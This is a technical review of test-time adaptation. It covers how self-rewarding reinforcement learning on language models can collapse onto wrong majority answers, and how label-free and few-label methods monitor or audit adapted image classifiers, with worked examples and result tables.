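*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training. It classed problems by the percentage of the model's answers that were right. If this started below 15%, the problem was "learned" if it reached at least 50% by the end and "always wrong" if it did not. A "degraded" problem started at 50% or higher and then fell by more than 20 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of problems in each class.

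| Model and benchmark | Always wrong | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 36.4 | 53.8 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 55.4 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 20.2 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 47.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The share of problems that a model always gets wrong grows with difficulty, but degradation was worst for the weaker model on the easiest benchmark. A model can lose accuracy only on problems that it sometimes solves. Lin and colleagues suggest that the risk is greatest at moderate difficulty, where a model can repeatedly produce the same plausible wrong answer but cannot recover once that answer wins the vote.

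### Runs in which agreement rises and accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues give the clearest example of this failure. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 and tracked accuracy and agreement, the share of answers that match the majority. Agreement rose towards 100%, but almost none of the pseudo-labels were right, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

Wang and colleagues report some much larger losses on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The table gives accuracy in percent and marks runs that failed before the end as "collapsed". RENT, much like entropy minimisation, rewards the model for being confident instead of for agreeing with a vote. PC-Dr.DPO, Wang and colleagues' own voting method, updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close.

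| Model | No adaptation | RENT | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5 | 5.2 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | collapsed | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.2 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.5 | 15.4 | collapsed | 45.8 |

Across five models and six benchmarks, TTRL, which uses majority voting, improved accuracy in 23 of 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. RENT, which rewards confidence directly, collapsed in eleven. Voting therefore appears safer, though neither method is reliable for small models. Wang and colleagues used a fixed amount of training and measured accuracy at the end, so a late collapse counted against a method. Studies that report only a run's best accuracy would miss such collapses.

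The AIME results also suggest that the adapted models had almost stopped varying their answers. Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over 32 answers to each of 30 problems, so scores could vary in steps of 1/960. But four of TTRL's five scores on AIME 2024 are multiples of 1/30. This would happen if the model got each problem either always right or always wrong.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes more generally that methods that take their rewards from the model itself amplify the model's existing preferences, so they help when its confidence matches its correctness. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In the study's experiments, all of these methods eventually collapsed, whatever the settings.

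### The period in which correct answers die out

Lin and colleagues described an intermediate stage in May 2026. At first, the majority vote can switch between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one from one step to the next. Then the wrong answer starts to win regularly, and each win makes the correct answer rarer. Eventually the model almost never produces the correct answer, so reinforcement learning has no correct answers left to reward. They call the early period, when recovery is still possible, the "correct-answer extinction window".

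For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, among problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never in the final third. While the majority answers were still changing often, 41.1% of the sampled answers were correct, compared with 3.3% after the majorities had settled.

When a model gives two results almost equally often, chance can decide which one gets more votes. Suppose it gives the right result 30% of the time and one particular wrong result 25% of the time. The wrong result will get more votes than the right one in about a third of samples of 16 answers, and in about a quarter of samples of 64. A few such votes early in training could reverse the model's preference. More answers per vote would make this less likely, and Wang and colleagues did find that training was steadier with 64 answers than with 16.

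Across three models and two benchmarks, Lin and colleagues classed 21.6% of problems as degraded and 0.7% as learned, and they conclude that the reported gains are largely an illusion of learning. But their categories make the method look worse than it is. For example, they count a rise in accuracy from 40% to 100% on a problem as no significant change. Users also benefit when a model becomes reliable on problems that it previously solved only some of the time.

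Their most striking result, that 53.8% of MATH-500 problems degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, is also hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy they report. Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by an average of 63 percentage points, so their final accuracy averaged at most 37%. Together with the figures for the other classes of problems, this limits final accuracy on the whole benchmark to about 31%. Yet they report that TTRL raised it from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different points in training.

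Wang and colleagues found less damage with the same model and benchmark. After adaptation, the model still solved about 90% of the problems that its majority answer had initially gotten right, and it also solved some new ones. The size of the loss evidently depends on the training procedure.

Yan and colleagues provide independent evidence that training narrows the range of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 with TTRL and tested it on AMC. The accuracy of single answers rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%, which makes the trained model less useful to someone who can check all 16.

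### Checking answers with a program

Researchers have proposed many remedies, but *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most still depend on how often each answer appears. T³RL, by Liao and colleagues, adds evidence from outside the vote. A second language model reads each answer and writes a short Python program to recompute the result. If the program's output matches the answer, that answer counts as several votes, for example five.

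In the example with 16 answers, the wrong result leads by five votes to four. If one right answer and no wrong answers pass the check, the right result wins by eight votes to five. If one right answer and one wrong answer pass, the wrong result still wins by nine votes to eight.

T³RL was more accurate than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Liao and colleagues tested. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 36.4% to 40.0% for Qwen3-4B. The first gain is only one and a half of the benchmark's 30 problems, although it is an average over repeated tests. On MATH-500, the gains were between 1 and 2.2 points.

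Liao and colleagues separated the effects of the two sources of outside information, Python and the second model. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, a separate checking model without Python raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and adding Python raised it to 20.8%. When the trained model wrote the checking programs itself, accuracy was only 16.7%. For two other models, self-checking with Python worked almost as well as using a separate model.

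The checking model correctly judged only about 73% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's answers, so giving verified answers extra votes worked better than discarding all the others. In a test where the checking model and the trained model each had 0.5 billion parameters, checking lowered average accuracy to 14.3%, from 15.7% with ordinary voting. The smaller checking model often copied the answer it was supposed to check into a program that just printed it, which added no independent evidence.

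The benefit was largest on logic puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. An unadapted model solved 52.1% of them, and TTRL lowered this to 48.6%. T³RL, which used a logic solver instead of Python, reached 78.5%. These puzzles are unusually well suited to the method because a solver can check a complete solution exactly, and there is no comparable test for questions about history or ethics.

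### Abstaining and penalising unlikely answers

SCRL, a method by Yan and colleagues, uses only the model's own outputs. It assigns a positive pseudo-label only if the leading result has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the example with 16 answers, the wrong result has 31% and leads by six points, so SCRL assigns no positive pseudo-label. But these thresholds don't block a wrong result with a strong lead. If it had six votes and the right one had three, it would meet both conditions.

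SCRL also penalises an answer if its result gets less than 12.5% of the votes and the model's word choices were more uncertain than in its average answer to that question. This relies on the observation that unlikely answers are usually wrong. On AIME 2024, for instance, the average entropy of Qwen2.5-3B's word choices was 0.208 in right answers and 0.288 in wrong ones. A correct answer that appears only once and with high uncertainty would still be penalised.

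If all seven scattered answers in the example qualify for the penalty, they each get an advantage of about $-1.13$ and the other nine each get $+0.88$, ignoring a small adjustment for uncertainty. Training then no longer makes the four right answers less likely, but the penalty doesn't distinguish them from the five wrong ones, which also become more likely and whose shared result stays in the lead.

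SCRL produced large gains on some difficult benchmarks. With 32 answers per vote, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 26.9% on AIME 2025 with SCRL, compared with 16.8% with TTRL. Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.9% without adaptation, 2.6% with TTRL and 8.4% with SCRL. Its SCRL score fell to 3.9% without the abstaining rule and to 1.2% without the penalties. On AMC, which is easier, removing the abstaining rule made almost no difference.

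SCRL can also abstain too often. On Minerva, a set of science problems, Qwen2.5-3B was 31.6% accurate with TTRL and 29.5% with SCRL. Yan and colleagues explain that the model's answers varied widely, and that correct answers with different rounding or notation split the vote, so SCRL often found no clear leader. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with SCRL, reaching 41.6% on Minerva, while with TTRL it peaked at 14.5% before getting worse.

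### Protecting minority answers

TTRL-Guard, a method from Lin and colleagues, is meant to act before the correct answer disappears. While the majority answer to a question keeps changing, it reduces the rewards and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Later, it skips some updates on questions where the vote was once contested but has since settled.

In the example, the right result qualifies because it has exactly a quarter of the votes. At the method's strongest setting, and if it normalises the minority rewards like the others, the advantage of each right answer rises from $-0.67$ to about $+0.05$, while that of each wrong majority answer falls from 1.48 to 0.86. The model keeps producing the right result for longer, but the wrong one still becomes more likely relative to it. A second wrong result with four votes would benefit in the same way.

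For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of problems that lost any accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0%. The share that the model always got wrong fell only from 36.4% to 35.2%. The method mainly preserves what the model could already do. Lin and colleagues expect it to work best when initial accuracy is between about 30% and 70%, and warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another.

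PC-Dr.DPO also uses no outside information. It trains on pairs of answers, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't, and limits the size of the update when agreement is low. It also stores the answers to a question once they all agree. If a later vote on that question produces a different result, the model trains on the stored answers instead. This protects unanimous answers from being overwritten, whether or not they are correct.

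Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 cases, though in two of these every method collapsed. It improved on the unadapted model in 27 cases, compared with 23 for TTRL. They designed it to reduce the harm from votes that go wrong by chance, and do not claim that it corrects the model's answers to questions on which it consistently favours a wrong result.

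*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, 2026) presents SCOPE, which looks for agreement within smaller groups of answers, formed by balancing reasoning quality against answer variety. SCOPE improved accuracy by a relative 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B, it had a slightly higher average accuracy than TTRL-Guard (29.6% versus 29.2%), but on Qwen2.5-7B it did worse than plain TTRL.

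### Adaptation to reduce social bias in text

Some researchers use test-time adaptation to reduce prejudice and abusive language in generated text. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) presents CAP-TTA, which scores a language model's text for both as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, CAP-TTA makes a few training updates to a small add-on module and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A matrix computed before deployment rescales these updates to make them more stable. The method can also draw on a collection of safe texts.

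Updating the model only above the threshold saves computation and limits unnecessary changes. With settings that prioritise safety, CAP-TTA matched the best bias scores of methods that prompt a model to correct its own text, and its text was 12% more fluent.

Unlike a majority vote, the bias score measures the property that the method is meant to change, and the safe texts add outside information. But a faulty score can misdirect the updates, as a wrong majority answer can. If the scorer rates any mention of certain demographic groups as toxic, as some toxicity classifiers do, adaptation could lower the measured bias by training the model to leave those groups out of its stories.

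## Tests of ways to detect harm without labels

A hospital without labels can monitor an adapted classifier for warning signs, such as a change in its confidence or disagreement between versions of the model. The hospital can detect some failures this way, but no sign computed from unlabelled images can detect all of them, because two hospitals can produce identical images that require opposite decisions.

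### Same images, opposite decisions

Suppose adaptation raises a tumour classifier's accuracy at one hospital from 70% to 80%. If a second hospital had the same patches but with every label reversed, the same update would lower accuracy there from 30% to 20%.

No real hospital reverses every label, but a partial reversal is enough. *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, September 2026) constructs two domains with the same three kinds of input in the same proportions. The table shows this example with the two classes interpreted as tumour and normal.

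| Share of inputs | Original model | Adapted model | Tumours in domain A | Tumours in domain B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | tumour | normal | 25% | 75% |
| 25% | normal | tumour | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 30% | normal | normal | 18.75% | 6.25% |

Adaptation lowers the error from 56.25% to 25% in domain A and raises it from 21% to 52.75% in domain B.

Jhawar and Wang define a deployment as a target distribution together with the order and batches in which the inputs arrive. The evidence is the summary of the unlabelled inputs that the operator uses to choose an action, such as leaving the model alone or running Tent. The best action is identifiable if all the deployments that could have produced this evidence share at least one best action. Identifying the best action requires less information than estimating accuracy, since an operator could know that adaptation helps without knowing by how much.

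Their main theorem concerns two equally likely deployments that produce the same evidence but have different best actions. Any rule for choosing between the actions is then wrong at least half the time on average. If a wrong choice always adds at least $\Delta$ to the error, the average cost is at least $\Delta/2$, which is about 16 percentage points in the example. More unlabelled data don't help if the two deployments still look the same. If they look slightly different, the chance of a wrong choice is at least

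$\frac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical evidence and 1 for evidence that always tells the deployments apart. At a distance of 0.2, the choice is wrong at least 40% of the time.

The assumption that A and B are equally likely matters. If domains like A were 99 times as common as domains like B, always adapting would be right 99% of the time. Knowing how common each kind is requires information beyond the unlabelled images, such as labelled tests at other hospitals.

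### What a summary leaves out

Unlabelled images sometimes contain enough information to show whether adaptation will do harm, but a summary such as the mean score discards it. Suppose a classifier's scores centre on 2 for tumour and $-2$ for normal tissue, with a standard deviation of 1 and a decision threshold of 0. At one hospital the classes are balanced, but a new scanner raises every score by 1. Moving the threshold to the new mean lowers the error from 8.0% to 2.3%. At a second hospital the scores for each class are unchanged, but 75% of patches contain tumour, which also raises the mean by 1. Moving the threshold there increases the error from 2.3% to 11.9%. The mean is the same at both hospitals, but a histogram of the scores would show two equal humps at the first and two unequal humps at the second.

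Batch size matters too, because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the mean. For balanced classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, Jhawar and Wang prove that moving the threshold helps only if the shift exceeds a critical size of approximately

$\frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}$

where $n$ is the number of inputs in the batch. With the scores above and 64 patches, this is about 0.28.

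Their experiments examine a summary that ignores the order of the images. They compare Tent, DeYO, ROID, new normalisation statistics and no adaptation on 675 deployments built from CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted photographs in 100 classes. No adaptation was best in 339 deployments. In 270 pairs of deployments, the same images arrived in random order in one and in a correlated order in the other. The best action differed in 157 of these pairs, and in 33 of 36 similar pairs from DomainNet-126.

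Jhawar and Wang then trained programs to choose an action from unlabelled evidence and tested them on corruptions not used in training. Never adapting gave an average error 4.98 points above that of the best choice. MORPHEUS, an existing selector that ignores the order of the stream, reduced this gap to 1.17 points, and a selector that tracked changes along the stream reduced it to 0.31. When the deployments were instead generated at random, the order-aware selector lost its advantage, with a gap of 0.34 points compared with 0.21 for MORPHEUS.

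These selectors learned from deployments where the researchers had used true labels to measure which action was best, so their success doesn't contradict the theorem. They may fail at a hospital where the evidence relates to the best action differently than in their training examples.

### Betting against unchanged entropy

Protected adaptation tries to change a model only as much as the evidence of a shift justifies. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, measure that evidence with a betting game called POEM. The supplier first records the entropies of the model's predictions on held-out source patches, which requires no labels. For each new patch, the method computes $u$, the share of source entropies below the new patch's entropy. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

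The game starts with one unit of play money and multiplies it after each patch by

$1 + \epsilon\,(u - \tfrac12)$

The stake $\epsilon$ lies between $-2$ and 2 and depends only on earlier patches. With $\epsilon = 1$, a patch with $u = 0.9$ multiplies the money by 1.4, and one with $u = 0.1$ multiplies it by 0.6. If the entropies have not changed, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If a new scanner gave every patch $u = 0.7$, the money would pass 20 units after 17 patches at the same stake.

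The stake also sets the size of the update. POEM computes

$Q(u) = \tfrac12\epsilon u^2 + \left(1-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\right)u$

and trains the model to move the patch's entropy to the source entropy at that rank. With $\epsilon = 1$, a patch at the 90th percentile gets a target at about the 86th. With $\epsilon = 0$, the target equals the current entropy and the model stays as it is. Entropy minimisation has no such resting point.

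POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with images arriving one at a time. Tent reached 62.2% and EATA 64.1%. On a ResNet-50, POEM was only 0.3 points better than EATA. On ordinary ImageNet images, all the methods kept roughly the original accuracy, but POEM changed the model's weights and calibration least.

The game would be a reliable warning of harm only if a normal pattern of entropies meant normal accuracy. POEM can detect a model that becomes unusually confident, because $u$ then stays close to 0 and a negative stake wins. But it would not detect a model that mistakes dark normal tissue for tumour with its usual confidence. The bets also respond only to the average of $u$, so they can miss a shift that makes the model more certain about half the patches and less certain about the other half.

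The game can also give needless warnings. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class frequencies alone could trigger adaptation, for example if one class normally has higher entropies than the other.

### Alarms with a limit on false alarms

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, try to detect when an adapted model has become too inaccurate to use. They track the running error, the average error since deployment, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the source error by more than a set tolerance, usually five percentage points. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one planned check, so an operator who checks after every batch will eventually get a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability.

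With true labels, this works for any kind of shift, provided the data are independent. Without labels, the method calls a prediction uncertain if its top probability falls below a threshold. The error can be written as

$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{uncertain}) - P(\text{uncertain, right}) + P(\text{confident, wrong})$

The first term on the right needs no labels. Schirmer and colleagues replace the second with its value on labelled source data and drop the third, which gives a lower bound on the error. The bound is valid if, on average over time,

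$P(\text{uncertain, right}) \le P_0(\text{uncertain, right}) + P(\text{confident, wrong})$

where $P_0$ refers to the source domain. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then limited, to 20% in their tests.

Confident mistakes make this condition easier to meet but leave the bound further below the true error. Suppose predictions are uncertain but correct on 6% of source patches. At a new hospital, they are uncertain on 12% of patches, half of them wrong, and confident but wrong on another 30%. The true error is 36%, but the bound is $12\% - 6\% = 6\%$. The condition and the false-alarm guarantee both hold, but the alarm never goes off.

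The method did well in less adversarial tests. On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for each of several adaptation methods, including Tent, CoTTA and SAR. It raised no alarm on uncorrupted images, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance.

The method also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by running Tent with a very high learning rate. It probably succeeded because it resets its threshold after each update by running the adapted model on up to 1,000 labelled source images. A collapsed model gets most of these wrong too, so the threshold rises until nearly every prediction counts as uncertain. Resetting the threshold this way would not reveal damage confined to images from the new hospital, such as the damage pseudo-labelling did on Camelyon17 in tests by Sagawa and colleagues.

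The monitor uses a running average of the error, so it is slow to detect late failures. If a model has a 10% error for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 50%, the average needs another 143 batches to pass 15%, even with perfect knowledge of the labels. The monitor also compares this average with the source error, not with the unadapted model's error at the same hospital, so an alarm can sound while adaptation is helping. A second monitor on the unadapted model is not yet a reliable remedy, because the condition failed throughout the stream when Schirmer and colleagues monitored such a model on heavily corrupted images. Checking the condition requires labels from the target domain.

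### Agreement between copies of one model

The rate of disagreement between models can directly estimate their error rate if their probabilities are calibrated. Suppose 80% of models classify a certain kind of patch as tumour and 20% as normal, and 80% of these patches do contain tumour. A randomly chosen model is right with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and two randomly chosen models agree with the same probability. The disagreement rate and the error rate are therefore both 32%.

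Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, create the copies with dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapted model. They compare the full model's answers with those of ten such copies. Confident mistakes break the calibration assumption, because the copies then agree on the wrong answer. AETTA therefore raises the estimated error when a batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes:

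$\text{estimated error} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3} \times \text{disagreement}$

$E$ is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and $E_{\max}$ is its value when all classes are equally common.

The next table shows how many percentage points each of four estimates was from the true accuracy as a model went through the corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without a reset. Tent and EATA damaged the model in this test, while SAR and CoTTA improved it.

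| Estimate based on | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.3 | 76.6 | 24.1 | 36.3 |
| Agreement before and after an update | 80.9 | 94.0 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Accuracy on labelled source data | 11.0 | 1.7 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| AETTA | 5.9 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Agreement between successive versions failed worst on the damaged models, because each version repeated the previous one's mistakes. Accuracy on source data exposed the damage but greatly overestimated the performance of the models that adaptation had improved. AETTA was the only estimate that worked in all four cases, though in other tests its average error reached 20 points.

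The correction relies on errors skewing the predictions and on the true classes being balanced. The multiplier would be 4.4 at the hospital where the classifier called 85% of patches normal. If the copies disagreed on 2% of patches there, AETTA would estimate the error at 9%, when the classifier actually got about 36% wrong. If a model confuses the classes equally in both directions, its predictions stay balanced and the multiplier is 1. At a hospital where 10% of patches contain tumour, a model that predicts the correct proportions would get a multiplier of 9.7, so 3% disagreement would become an estimated error of 29%.

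Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to restore the original weights, instead of resetting them periodically. This raised accuracy by 36.8 points for Tent and 48.6 for EATA. But a reset triggered by a false alarm discards useful adaptation, and accuracy fell by five or six points for three methods that had been working well.

### Agreement across many networks

Another way to estimate target accuracy is to compare separately trained networks. If we plot many networks' target accuracy against their source accuracy on a probit scale, the points often lie close to a straight line. The rates at which pairs of networks agree on source and target data often follow the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an operator can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its known source accuracy. For example, if the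 line has a slope of 0.76 and no offset, a network with 95% source accuracy should have about 89% target accuracy.

The pattern breaks down for some shifts, including Camelyon17, but Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adaptation restores it. At the Camelyon17 test hospital, accuracy estimates were off by an average of 12.9 points for unadapted networks and 2.3 points after Tent. For noisy CIFAR-10 images, the error fell from more than ten points to 2.3.

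They explain this through the networks' features. Before adaptation, the class averages for clean and noisy images pointed in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.69. Tent raised the similarity to 0.99 and also restored the shape of the features' spread, so the remaining difference was mostly one of scale. Earlier work had proved that, for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, such a difference puts all accuracies exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, where $\alpha$ is the factor by which the class averages grow or shrink and $\gamma$ is the factor for the spread.

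The pattern was weaker after T3A, which changes only the last layer, and some networks adapted with very low learning rates also deviated from the line. The method needs several networks and some source data, though 5% of the original data gave nearly the same estimates. It can also help choose settings without target labels.

Networks that learned the same shortcut can agree because they make the same mistakes. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiment on coloured digits, the ordinary model was only 9.9% accurate after self-training when colour indicated the wrong class for 90% of the images. Two such models would each be wrong on about 90% of the images, so both would be wrong on at least 80%, and with only two classes they would give the same answer on all of those. Accuracy estimates based on their agreement would be far too high. Tumour classifiers trained on data from the same hospitals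 could likewise share a reliance on the stain.

### Asking for a few labels during adaptation

In active test-time adaptation, the model's operator can obtain true labels for a limited number of incoming images. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gui, Li and Ji, 2024) introduced this setting with a fixed limit on the number of labels for the whole stream. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) reduced the requirement to one label per batch.

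*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) goes further by labelling one image in only some batches. It counts the confident predictions in each batch and requests a label when the count is high compared with recent batches, while keeping to the budget. It then selects the image on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly moving average of the model. The update combines cross-entropy on the labelled image with entropy minimisation on the batch.

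On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, a ResNet-50 had an error of 58.0% without labels. One label for every five batches of 64 images, or about 94 labels for 30,000 images, lowered the error to 53.9%. One label in every batch lowered it to 51.2%, so a fifth of the labels gave about 60% of the improvement.

Some of this improvement is also possible without labels. The table compares error rates, in percent, with those of ETA, the best label-free method in these tests. The last two rows are averages over ImageNet-R and two other sets of unusual images.

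| Test | ETA, no labels | One label per two batches | One label per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, no resets | 56.9 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet-C, reset for each corruption | 52.0 | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| Unusual images, ResNet-50 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Unusual images, vision transformer | 61.4 | 57.6 | 56.6 |

Labels helped most on the transformer and on the long stream, where errors from adapting without labels can accumulate. When the model restarted for each corruption, adapting with one label every two batches did slightly worse than ETA, which uses no labels. Three earlier methods, two of which used three labels per batch, also did worse than ETA in that test.

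Huzaifa and colleagues report that active methods lose accuracy sharply when labels arrive late, which would be a problem if a pathologist took a day to respond. Their selection rule also favours images whose predictions are still changing. A dark normal patch that the model has always confidently called tumour would rarely be selected, so a consistent mistake could go unlabelled. The requested labels also don't provide a fair estimate of accuracy, because the selected images aren't a random sample.

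### Auditing with a few labels

To decide whether adaptation is doing harm, a hospital needs labels only for patches on which the original and adapted models disagree, because the two are equally accurate on the rest. In Jhawar and Wang's example, the models disagree on 70% of inputs. The adapted model is right on about 72% of these in domain A and 27% in domain B. If a pathologist labels a random 15 of the inputs on which the models disagree, and the hospital keeps whichever model is right more often, it chooses the better model about 97% of the time. Without those labels, no method could choose correctly more than 50% of the time when the domains are equally likely.

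The hospital needs more labels when the two models are closer in accuracy on the patches where they disagree. If the adapted model is right on 55% of those patches, the hospital needs roughly 270 labels to choose the better model 95% of the time. It can use these labels to compare the models, but it needs labels from a random sample of all patches to tell whether either is good enough to use.

For continued monitoring, the labelled version of the alarm by Schirmer and colleagues avoids the assumption about confidence. They tested it with a label for every image, whereas a hospital would label a small random share and wait longer for an alarm. In the earlier example with a true error of 36%, suppose the source error is 8% and the tolerance is five points, so the limit is 13%. Using a standard bound with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a single check would typically need about 35 random labels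 to show that the error had passed the limit. Repeated checks need somewhat more. These calculations assume independent labels, so the patches should come from different patients, not from neighbouring parts of one slide.
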